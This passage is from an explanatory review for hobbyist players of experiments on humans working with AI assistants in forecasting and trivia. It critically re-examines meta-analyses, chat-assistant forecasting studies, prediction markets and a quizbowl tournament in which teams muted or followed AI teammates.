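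| Experiments | *g* against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced open-ended content such as text or images. Picking a captain, a bet or a chess move is a decision task. The gain in creation tasks is estimated from 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) describes the results more positively, saying that in many creative tasks combinations of humans and AI were "often better" than the best of either alone.

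Results differ more by whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others. People used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

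Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simple calculation is consistent with this. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks would then have left room for synergy, but people achieved most of it only with the birds. On the reviews, people working alone did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for judging the AI's answers.

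The averages are a limited guide for players. By the usual measure, 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any single pastime. The baseline is the higher of the two parties' scores, and luck will have raised it slightly where those scores were close. Most of the AI systems were classifiers that predate today's chat assistants. The participants included doctors and students, but many were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and may know little about the subject.

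### Experiments without feedback

Most participants also had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the experiments in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Half of the effect sizes came from conditions with 30 trials or fewer, and nine in ten came from studies that lasted a single session. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants found out whether their answers were right.

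Where people received such feedback, the average *g* against the better of the two alone was 0.12, and where they did not it was −0.17. The evidence for a difference is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4, meaning the data were only 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. In experiments where the AI explained its answers, *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, and the Bayes factor was 21. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the explained answers were right.

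No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the gap. At least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from the paper with Bansal's law-school questions. Person and AI were evenly matched there, which favours synergy with or without feedback. The direction of the result held, though, when Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of Vaccaro's other factors added in turn. They also found, in three datasets that recorded individual trials, that people learned over time to side with a stronger AI only when the cases held usable clues about when to do so.

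### Generative AI in the 2026 update

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) automate their earlier review. AI agents search for peer-reviewed experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with hardly any overlap with the earlier set. People with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments shrinks that gap to *g* = −0.20. A second AI system, from a different company, checked samples of the work. It found no errors in the figures from the 30 papers it rechecked, and agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading.

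The two figures from 2026 rest on very different amounts of evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the rest cannot show whether a person added anything to the AI's answer. The intervals of the 2024 and 2026 shortfalls overlap, so the larger shortfall does not establish that synergy has become rarer. Because peer review is slow, the experiments will mostly have used models older than those players have now.

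Combinations did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, because the team tested many factors without correcting for their number. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. In the press release, Malone suggested a division in which the AI does background research, data analysis and predictions while people supply context. The AI would then be more than a research aid, because it would make the prediction, even if the person could change it.

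### A player with a season of feedback

Hobbyists get the feedback that most of these experiments left out, but its quality varies. A trivia player learns the right answer within seconds, and a correspondence chess player can go back over a finished game move by move. In fantasy football the result arrives every week but is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, and a political forecast may take months to resolve. Berger and colleagues note that accurate, prompt feedback helps people learn, while noisy or late feedback hinders them.

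The 2015 experiments show that a short record can mislead. After 15 forecasts in the admissions task, 29 of the 90 people who saw both records had not seen the model come out ahead, although it was better overall. In the first airline experiment, where the model's lead was much larger, only 7 of 99 people had not seen it come out ahead after ten forecasts. A fantasy manager who compares their own captain picks with an AI's halfway through a season has a record of about the same length. If the AI's true lead is small, the manager could easily conclude that they are the better judge.

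Like the participants who were put off algorithms, regular players are choosing between the AI's judgement and their own, and they see the AI's mistakes every week. Expertise may help a manager notice when the AI has missed something, as the bird experiment suggests, or lead them to discount advice, as the security professionals did. The laboratory remedy of small adjustments suits tournament forecasters best, since they can limit their changes to a few percentage points and exceed that limit only when they know a fact that the AI lacks.

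The laboratory models stayed the same throughout the experiments, so what participants learned about them stayed true. The model behind a chat assistant can change mid-season. A manager who stopped trusting it in October because it ignored injuries may still be avoiding it in March for a fault it no longer has.

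## Experiments with chat assistants in forecasting

The formulas and classifiers in most of those experiments gave each participant one answer per case. A forecaster with a chat assistant can ask for background facts, a probability, objections to their own number, or all of these in turn, so two people can get very different help from the same model. Researchers testing such assistants on real forecasts therefore need to know whether people improve and which kind of use helps.

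### A careful assistant and a careless one

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people from an online research panel six questions about the end of that year (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024; journal version 2025). Each answer was a number, such as the value of a share index or an exchange rate, and people could enter any number.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. Two had no web access and ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. The careful one had instructions to work like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, by starting from how often similar things had happened, weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range. The careless one had instructions to ignore past trends, take extreme positions and present them as reasonable. The control group's assistant ran on an older, weaker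 model, davinci-003, and had instructions not to forecast at all. Everybody had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the assistant as much or as little as they liked.

Errors on a share index and on a count of migrants are in different units, so Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They also limited extreme values. The last two columns show each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

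| Question | Error, control group | Error with careful assistant | Error with careless assistant | Careful assistant's own miss | Careless assistant's own miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% | 13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% | 471% |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% | 57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% | 46% |
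| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% | 322% |
| Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

The average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the careless one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant, which is surprising because the careless one was built to give bad advice.

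The Bitcoin question explains much of this. It concerned the hash rate, which measures the computing power behind the currency. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher among people with the careless assistant, so more of them came near the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many of the others confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the careful assistant and 0.47 with the careless one. These are reductions of 41% and 29%, and the careful assistant was significantly better than the careless one. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

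They also compared the groups by their medians, which a few wild answers hardly affect. Leaving out the Bitcoin question again, the medians averaged 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the careless one. By this measure the careless assistant made forecasts worse. It lowered the average error mainly because fewer of its users gave absurd answers, and seeing any number of roughly the right size would prevent those. Tournament forecasters who have to state a probability can't be wrong by a factor of 100,000, so this part of the gain probably wouldn't carry over to them.

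Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain most, as weaker workers had in several studies of office work. They used three short probability questions to sort people into a more skilled and a less skilled half, and the gain from either assistant was practically the same in both halves. This is weak evidence about the effect of skill, because the sorting barely worked. The more skilled half did only 0.06 better on the main questions, a difference that was not significant. One of the three sorting questions asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike anywhere in the world in the next six weeks, which is close to certain.

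### Copying or thinking

Since a bad assistant seemed to help about as much as a good one, Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself, with its talk of numbers and uncertainty, made people think harder. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group's forecasts came straight from the assistant. People who used the careful assistant had an error of 0.68 on the scale in the table, and the published averages don't show whether the assistant alone would have done better or worse. If its error had been 0.50, its users would have failed to use part of what it offered. If it had been 0.68, plain copying could explain the whole gain, and if it had been 0.80, the users would have added something of their own.

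The assistants' direct forecasts narrow this down only slightly. The careless assistant's forecast was worse on all six questions, but its users did better than the careful assistant's users on three of them, which would be strange if everyone had copied those forecasts. But the direct forecasts are percentages on a different scale, and a chat assistant can give different numbers in different conversations, so people may have copied numbers that the researchers didn't get when they queried it.

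The study also had no group without AI. The control group's assistant was weaker than the others and, unlike them, refused to forecast, so the gain could come from either difference. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that people did worse with an assistant than they would have without one, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

### Ming's three styles of use

A smaller and more recent experiment includes the missing groups. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used 30 live questions from the real-money prediction market Polymarket. The questions were settled between November 2025 and January 2026. The main study had 78 adults from Berkeley, California, in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions drawn at random from the 30, and each member then entered their own forecast. Twelve teams worked without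 AI, and the other 14 could each use one of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro). The models also forecast all 30 questions alone.

Ming then sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they had worked with it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always forecasts 50% would score 25.

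| Forecasters | People | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 | – |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 3.5 | – |

Taken at face value, the table shows that how a person uses an assistant matters far more than having one. Ming also reports that the Cyborgs scored much higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking (seeing things from someone else's point of view). She describes the study as a pilot meant to produce hypotheses, and there are good reasons to treat it that way.

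The experiment did not assign people to styles. Nine people reasoned back and forth and nine others sought confirmation without being told to, so the Cyborgs may have forecast better because they were already better forecasters. Among people without AI, intellectual humility was strongly associated with accuracy (a correlation of −0.66 with error), so a group selected for humility should do well with or without a model.

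Nine people also provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would, because teammates discussed the same ten questions and will have made similar errors. Ming nevertheless analysed them as independent individuals. The number of members in each of the three styles is divisible by three, as it would be if whole teams shared a style. If they did, the results for Cyborgs and Validators rest on three teams each.

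The Validators' 31.7 is worse than the 25 they would have got by saying 50% every time, although the interval includes 25. Uncertainty alone doesn't produce such a score, but overconfidence can. For example, someone who says 90% ten times and is wrong four times scores 33. People may plausibly become overconfident when a model agrees with their guess, but a single team that was confidently wrong together could account for much of this average.

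The Cyborgs' 3.8 does not beat the market's 3.5 either, although Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" it. It is better than the 4.6 that GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro each scored alone, but the models forecast all 30 questions and each team only ten, so easier questions could explain the 0.8 gap. Ming doesn't report which models the Cyborgs had. The label "Automator" also doesn't fit well with a score of 10.4, because someone who copied a model's forecasts should score about the same as the model, and even Llama, the weakest of the four, scored 7.1 alone.

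Ming's questions were unusual. The market's score of 3.5 is what a forecaster would get by giving the correct outcome an 81% chance every time. GPT-4o scored 4.6, whereas *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports 18.3 for the same model on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Either most of Ming's questions had nearly certain answers or the models had access to information that amounted to the market's price. Ming doesn't say whether participants could look up that price, which would have given them a score of 3.5 without any reasoning. She plans to fix the timing of forecasts relative to the market in a larger repeat of the study.

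The narrow intervals are harder to explain. For the 35 people without AI, the interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet the average score of a well-calibrated forecaster who always said 70% would vary by about 5 points depending on which ten of the 30 questions they drew. Ming mentions the low variation but does not explain it. She also excluded one person whose Brier score was negative. A squared error can't be negative, so at least one forecast was recorded or scored incorrectly.

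The overall averages can be compared without sorting people into styles. The 42 people with AI scored 13.6 on average, weighted by the number of people in each style, which is about one point better than the 14.7 of people without it. The standard error of the 13.6 is nearly two points even if one treats all 42 as independent. The models alone scored 5.5. If the scores can be trusted, access to a model therefore produced little or no augmentation on average and certainly no synergy, and most people would have done better by submitting the model's number. It remains a hypothesis that a minority can do more with a model by arguing with it, and testing this would require assigning the styles at random.

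### Markets with people, programs or both

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) also compared people alone, AI alone and both together. In markets held in April 2023, 97 researchers bought and sold contracts on whether a published finding would hold up when the study was repeated. The AI traders were simple programs rather than chat assistants. They were trained on the results of 402 earlier repeat studies and bought contracts on papers similar to those in their training data. The closing price served as the market's probability.

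The researchers ran all three kinds of market for three fields, with five papers in each. The figures are average absolute errors, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.50.

| Field | Programs alone | People alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |

Markets that mixed people and programs forecast better than either group alone in economics and sociology. In economics the margin was 0.003. In sociology it came from one paper, whose finding held up. The people-only market gave that finding a 23% chance of holding up, and the mixed market gave it 77%. On the other four sociology papers, people alone and mixed markets were practically level. In psychology, adding the programs made the forecasts much worse than people's own. Averaged over all 15 papers, people alone had an error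 of 0.443, mixed markets 0.453 and programs alone 0.484. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets "consistently matched or outperformed" the alternatives, but the psychology results contradict this.

The result is still instructive because the AI was the weaker party. Someone trading against many programs can't inspect each one's reasoning and ignore it when it is wrong. The programs move the price regardless, and 15 papers are too few to show whether they usually move it in a useful direction.

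### An assistant that brings facts to the group

Forecasting with friends is closer to what many hobbyists do. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) had groups of four or five baseball fans discuss upcoming Major League games in a text chat for four and a half minutes each. In half of the groups, a program called Scout followed the conversation, looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources. The researchers designed Scout as a research aid that would supply evidence without giving an opinion on the result.

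The questions covered 34 games in August. Half asked for the winner and the margin, and half asked whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. Every group answered both kinds, and the groups with and without Scout swapped after each question. Groups with Scout picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it, and their error on a scale that included the margin was 25% lower. Scout made no significant difference on total runs. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans knew too little about run totals for extra facts to help.

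In one discussion, a group favoured the Boston Red Sox over the San Francisco Giants because they doubted the Giants' pitcher. Scout posted figures showing that he had pitched well recently. The group became less confident in Boston but still decided to forecast a Boston win by one or two runs. Boston won by two.

The gain in forecasting winners is promising but not yet secure. It is significant when the researchers analyse those games separately (*p* = 0.006), but not in their combined model of both kinds of question (*p* = 0.073). The groups' raw accuracy rests on few games, and several groups forecast each one, so an upset counts against all of them. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the chat platform. The study has no AI-alone group, and some games had strong favourites that anyone could have found by looking up the odds. Scout could search the whole web,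 so it may sometimes have presented a bookmaker's or an analyst's opinion as fact.

Schumann and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2024, in which groups chose players for a real fantasy baseball contest with the help of a program that answered questions about statistics. 85% of participants agreed that the program's information had made their group's decisions stronger. The study did not properly measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether they were right.

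### Combining answers without a conversation

A player can also skip the conversation and combine human and model forecasts by a fixed rule, such as averaging. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared this with letting a model combine them. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, for probabilities on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then showed each model the median forecast of the human entrants and asked it to revise its answer. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, gains the researchers put at 17% and 28%. A plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median did better, at 0.12.

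The models moved further when they had started further from the crowd's forecast, as they should, but averaging their original forecasts with the crowd's would still have given better results. The researchers had not planned the comparison with the average, and they counted three runs of each model on each question as separate forecasts, which gave 93 forecasts per model from only 31 questions. The tests also compare the average only with the models, not with the human median, so they do not establish synergy. A player who has a crowd's forecast and a chat assistant's can average them by hand, and asking the assistant to take the crowd into account may give a worse number.

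Weights can also depend on how sure each party is. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* gives every forecast the same weight, whereas *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) describes a method that learns how much to trust each party's stated confidence, then makes the final decision by formula. The test used 503 predictions about the results of neuroscience experiments. Versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, were more accurate overall than the human experts, but adding a person improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably.

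Asking several chatbots is a poorer way to get a second opinion. In Spiro's study, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated at 0.77 on average, though some of that is shared luck. The three models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, where lower is better. Based on Spiro's figures, averaging their forecasts would have scored about 0.150. The human crowd on Metaculus scored 0.084.

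If many forecasters consult the same few models, the crowd could lose some of the variety that makes it accurate. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved no closer to the models' answers than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. But the second measurement dates from early February 2023, when few people can have been using ChatGPT for forecasting, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about crowds in 2026.

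Players who want a person to approve every answer could use the rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). One person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the question independently, breaks the tie. On six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

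Under this rule, the AI's answer loses only when both people oppose it. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*, each person with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The rule then beats the AI alone only if

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

Two friends who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI by voting with it only if the AI's accuracy is below 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the majority vote reaches 80.5%, which is better than the AI alone and better than the 78.4% that three such friends reach by voting. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the vote reaches only 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. For friends who are each right 60% of the time, the limit on the AI's accuracy falls to 69%.

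Berger, Analytis and colleagues show that the room for improvement also shrinks when people and AI often make the same mistakes, and disappears when their answers are nearly identical. Most of the experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024, which left more room for improvement than current models do. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from Metaculus, placed bots ahead of the public and level with active forecasters, but behind the best. Two casual players who outvote such a bot are therefore more likely to overrule a right answer than if they had outvoted an older model.

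## A trivia tournament that recorded both delegation and adoption

Most of the experiments so far tested either delegation or adoption. In June 2025, Gor and colleagues recorded both in the same people at two trivia tournaments a week apart, one in person and one online. The 23 players formed nine teams of up to three. They came from quizbowl, an academic team quiz, and several had appeared on national game shows.

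The organisers, at the University of Maryland, had run contests between people and machines for years. In 2019, four former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* beat the organisers' program 190–160, as Carroll recounts in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o won all four of its games at one site, according to *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, a results page from QANTA, the Maryland project. For 2025, the organisers put people and AIs on the same teams.

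### One game, from draft to bonus

Outside participants built the AIs in a four-week open competition, using models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The 16 agents appear to be eight systems, each with one agent for each of the game's two kinds of question. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew them only by nicknames like Magicarp and had to learn by playing which ones were good.

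Each team drafted two AI teammates. In the preliminary rounds of the in-person tournament, teams picked their first AI in order from lowest to highest score and their second in reverse order, so weaker teams got first choice of the AIs that looked strongest.

A game has 20 "tossups", the races described earlier, with clues that get easier as the moderator reads. A team earns 10 points for buzzing in with a right answer. If a player interrupts with a wrong answer, the team loses 5 points and can't answer that question again. One AI heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and buzzed in with Willy Wonka at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked the moderator to mute it for the rest of the game.

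The team that wins a tossup gets a "bonus" of three linked questions worth 10 points each. These are the adoption questions. The moderator records the players' first answer but does not score it. The players then see the AIs' answers and settle on a final one, without having been told whether their first was right. Muted AIs still advise on bonuses, so a team can mute an AI whose buzzing it distrusts and still use its knowledge.

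### Muting too late and muting too early

Counting only tossup points, a buzz gains points on average if it is right more than a third of the time. About 71% of the AIs' buzzes were right, compared with 80% of people's. Muting therefore makes sense mainly for a weak AI, for a topic it handles badly, or when a human teammate would have answered correctly a few clues later. Teams seem to have understood this, muting AIs up to 30% more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs struggled, and leaving them on for literature and military history.

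Gor and colleagues compared each team's tossup points with what it would have scored by leaving both AIs on throughout, and with the most it could have scored by muting them if it had known the questions and what every AI would do in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and they captured 79% of the gain possible with hindsight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have won.

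By the same hindsight standard, only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by 9.8 questions on average. Teams could still get most of the gain from a slightly late mute. For example, a team that should have muted an AI from the start but did so after four questions would still benefit on the other 16.

Late muting is over-reliance. Players can see the harm because the AI gives a wrong answer in front of everyone and the team loses 5 points, though the team also learns something about the AI. The harm from early muting, which is under-reliance, is hidden because nobody finds out which tossups the AI would have won. Teams also could not correct an early mute, because it lasted for the rest of the game.

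Some muting will come late because a team has to see an AI make mistakes before it can tell that the AI is weak. Suppose half the AIs are right on 30% of their buzzes and half on 80%. If an unknown AI gets its first buzz wrong, the chance that it is a weak one rises from 50% to 78%. A team that mutes it then has acted sensibly, but is already late by the hindsight standard. Muting at the first mistake would also silence nearly half of the strong AIs within their first three buzzes. The 9% is therefore a poor measure of how well the players judged the evidence they had.

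The comparison leaves out the bonuses. Teams got 81.7% of bonus answers right, so winning a tossup brought a team about 25 bonus points on top of the tossup's 10. An early mute, or a wrong buzz on a question that a human teammate knew, could therefore lose a team much more than the tossup points suggest. Gor and colleagues also could not know whether a teammate would have answered correctly if the AI had not buzzed.

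The paper's counts are questionable. It gives 387 delegation decisions, but these are responses to tossups, and teams muted an AI only about 150 times. Even 150 is too many under the rules as described, because a mute lasts until the end of the game, so 24 games with four AI teammates each allow at most 96. The paper also gives the average mute as 3.4 questions too early. If 73% were late and 18% were early by an average of 9.8 questions, the overall average could be at most about one question early. The timing figures are best treated as rough estimates.

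### From 42.8% to 81.7%

| Bonus answers | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Its better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the first answer and the two AI answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

If teams could only have chosen among the three answers, they would have scored at most 81.2%. But they could also give a new answer after discussion. Sometimes one player had known the right answer but failed to persuade the others the first time. An AI's explanation might also mention the right answer even though the AI gave a different one.

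Gor and colleagues report that teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had been right at first. The 5.5% must be a share of all decisions, because teams lost roughly 3.5% of decisions by keeping a wrong answer or abandoning a right one, and so needed gains of about 4% to reach their final accuracy. If it were a share of the cases where nobody was right at first, the gain would be only one percentage point.

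Part of the gain may come from the marking. People marked the teams' answers, while a program called PEDANTS marked the AIs'. If the program wrongly rejected an AI's answer and the team then gave it, it would be recorded as a right answer that nobody had at first. There is some evidence of this. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, and in about half of those cases a team had rightly kept its own first answer. That leaves less than 4% for new answers, compared with the 5.5% recorded.

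So the half-point above 81.2% means little, but the four points above 77.6% are more reliable. Neither AI on a team can have done better than a perfect choice between the two, so the teams on average beat both of their AI teammates as well as their own first answers, which is synergy as defined earlier. This does not show that they would have beaten the best AI in the tournament, because that AI was right about 80% of the time by itself and only some teams had it.

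### How often teams chose wrongly

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, using the definitions of Schemmer and colleagues. An appendix gives the number of cases behind each rate, so readers can calculate the number of errors.

| Team's first answer | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (error: kept it although an AI was right) | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
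| – one AI gave the same wrong answer | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| – neither AI gave it | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Right (error: dropped it for a wrong AI answer) | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| – at least one AI agreed | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
| – neither AI agreed | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

The 998 and 666 add up to 1,664 decisions, but the paper reports 1,440, the most that 24 games with 20 three-part bonuses can produce. The 998 also seems to include questions that no AI answered correctly, where under-reliance was impossible. The accuracy table implies that a team was wrong and an AI right on about 38% of the 1,440 decisions, or 553. The 39 under-reliance errors would be 7% of those. Elsewhere the paper says that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which implies an under-reliance rate of 5.6%. Over-reliance rises to about 4% if we count only the questions on which at least one AI was wrong.

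Even the higher rates are low. In the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues, people who had been wrong took correct advice 30% of the time. The Maryland team had expected players to rely too much on the AIs, but Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* reports that skilled players often kept their own answers when an AI disagreed and were frequently right. Carroll's article gives the opposite impression, that people trust themselves too little. On the counts above, teams kept a wrong answer 39 times and gave up a right one 11 times.

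These counts miss some bad advice. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes teams that were discussing Luxembourg, the correct answer to a question about capital cities, when the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels drew them away. If a team had not yet settled on Luxembourg as its first answer, the record would show no over-reliance.

The paper's most striking result is that when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams kept the mistake in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Confident teams did so in 17 of 21 cases and unsure teams in 3 of 10. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the appendix shows at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other was wrong. A team that always kept its answer when one AI agreed and the other didn't would therefore have been right at least 183 times and missed a correct answer from the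 other AI 31 times. That is a good policy, and most of the 20 errors look like an unavoidable result of it.

A team could do better still by reading the explanations. In one online game, Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. One player said they trusted the second AI's citation more because it used the wording of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

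### What players went by

One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched the recordings and noted why teams chose as they did. The analysis covers 682 cases in which a team revised its answer, had a real choice to make and had at least one right answer available.

| Basis for the choice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The two AIs agreed | 375 | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
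| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the analysis leaves out questions on which everyone was wrong. When two AIs agreed against a wrong team, they were therefore right by construction. A team could fail only by dropping a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs shared, and no team did. The paper's text reports that over-reliance exceeded 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but its appendix shows no over-reliance errors in 421 cases of AI agreement. All 11 such errors happened when the AIs differed.

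Players seldom mentioned the AIs' confidence, but this result rests on 11 cases, too few to show that confidence is useless. In another user study, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), people were more likely to accept AI advice when the AI expressed high confidence, even if the advice was wrong. The quizbowl players had two AIs built by different people, so 90% from one might not mean the same as 90% from the other. They may also have been swayed by confidence without saying so on the recording.

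Gor and colleagues then looked for features of the explanations that predicted which AI players would follow or whether the AI was right. Quotation marks best predicted the players' choices, with 70% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing, followed by similarity to the wording of the question. Both predicted correctness only weakly. The best predictors of correctness were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and whether it cited specific clues as evidence (74%), compared with about 59% for always assuming that the AI is right. Citing clues was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Explanations that cited clues helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

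A player may not be able to reproduce the 76%. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and evidence, and several of the AIs also ran on GPT-4o. It may have rated an explanation highly partly because the answer matched its own.

### Learning over a few rounds

Teams chose better as the tournaments went on. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%, and the overall rate of bad decisions fell from 28% to 18%. Teams also learned which AIs to draft. The correlation between draft order and the points the AIs earned was 0.76 at the in-person event and 0.57 online, though the online figure is not significant with only eight systems.

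Factors other than learning may also explain the change. Each round had its own theme, so the questions changed as well as the players. The last rounds were playoffs, which weaker teams did not reach, and the finalists had a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted. Each session lasted about two hours, which is too short to show whether players would grow careless with an AI that had performed well, as a fantasy manager might over a season.

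### Why these teams achieved synergy

The 2024 meta-analysis found that people with an AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. These teams avoided that partly because they could tell when they didn't know an answer. According to the appendix, teams' first answers were right in 632 of 810 cases (78%) when they were confident, but in only 34 of 854 (4%) when they were unsure or had no answer. Unsure teams took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The final score of 81.7% implies that teams that had been confident ended up right about 90% of the time, so the AIs also corrected many of their confident mistakes.

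Fact-checkers handled this less well in an experiment described by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. They sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI alone.

Players had more to gain from judging the two AIs' answers against each other than from adding their own. At least one AI was right on 77.6% of questions, and counting the team's first answer as well raises that share to 81.2%, a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing perfectly between the two AIs instead of at random would gain 18.2 points. Trivia suits this kind of judging, since players can often recognise a right answer. Most laboratory participants, by contrast, had only one AI and no feedback.

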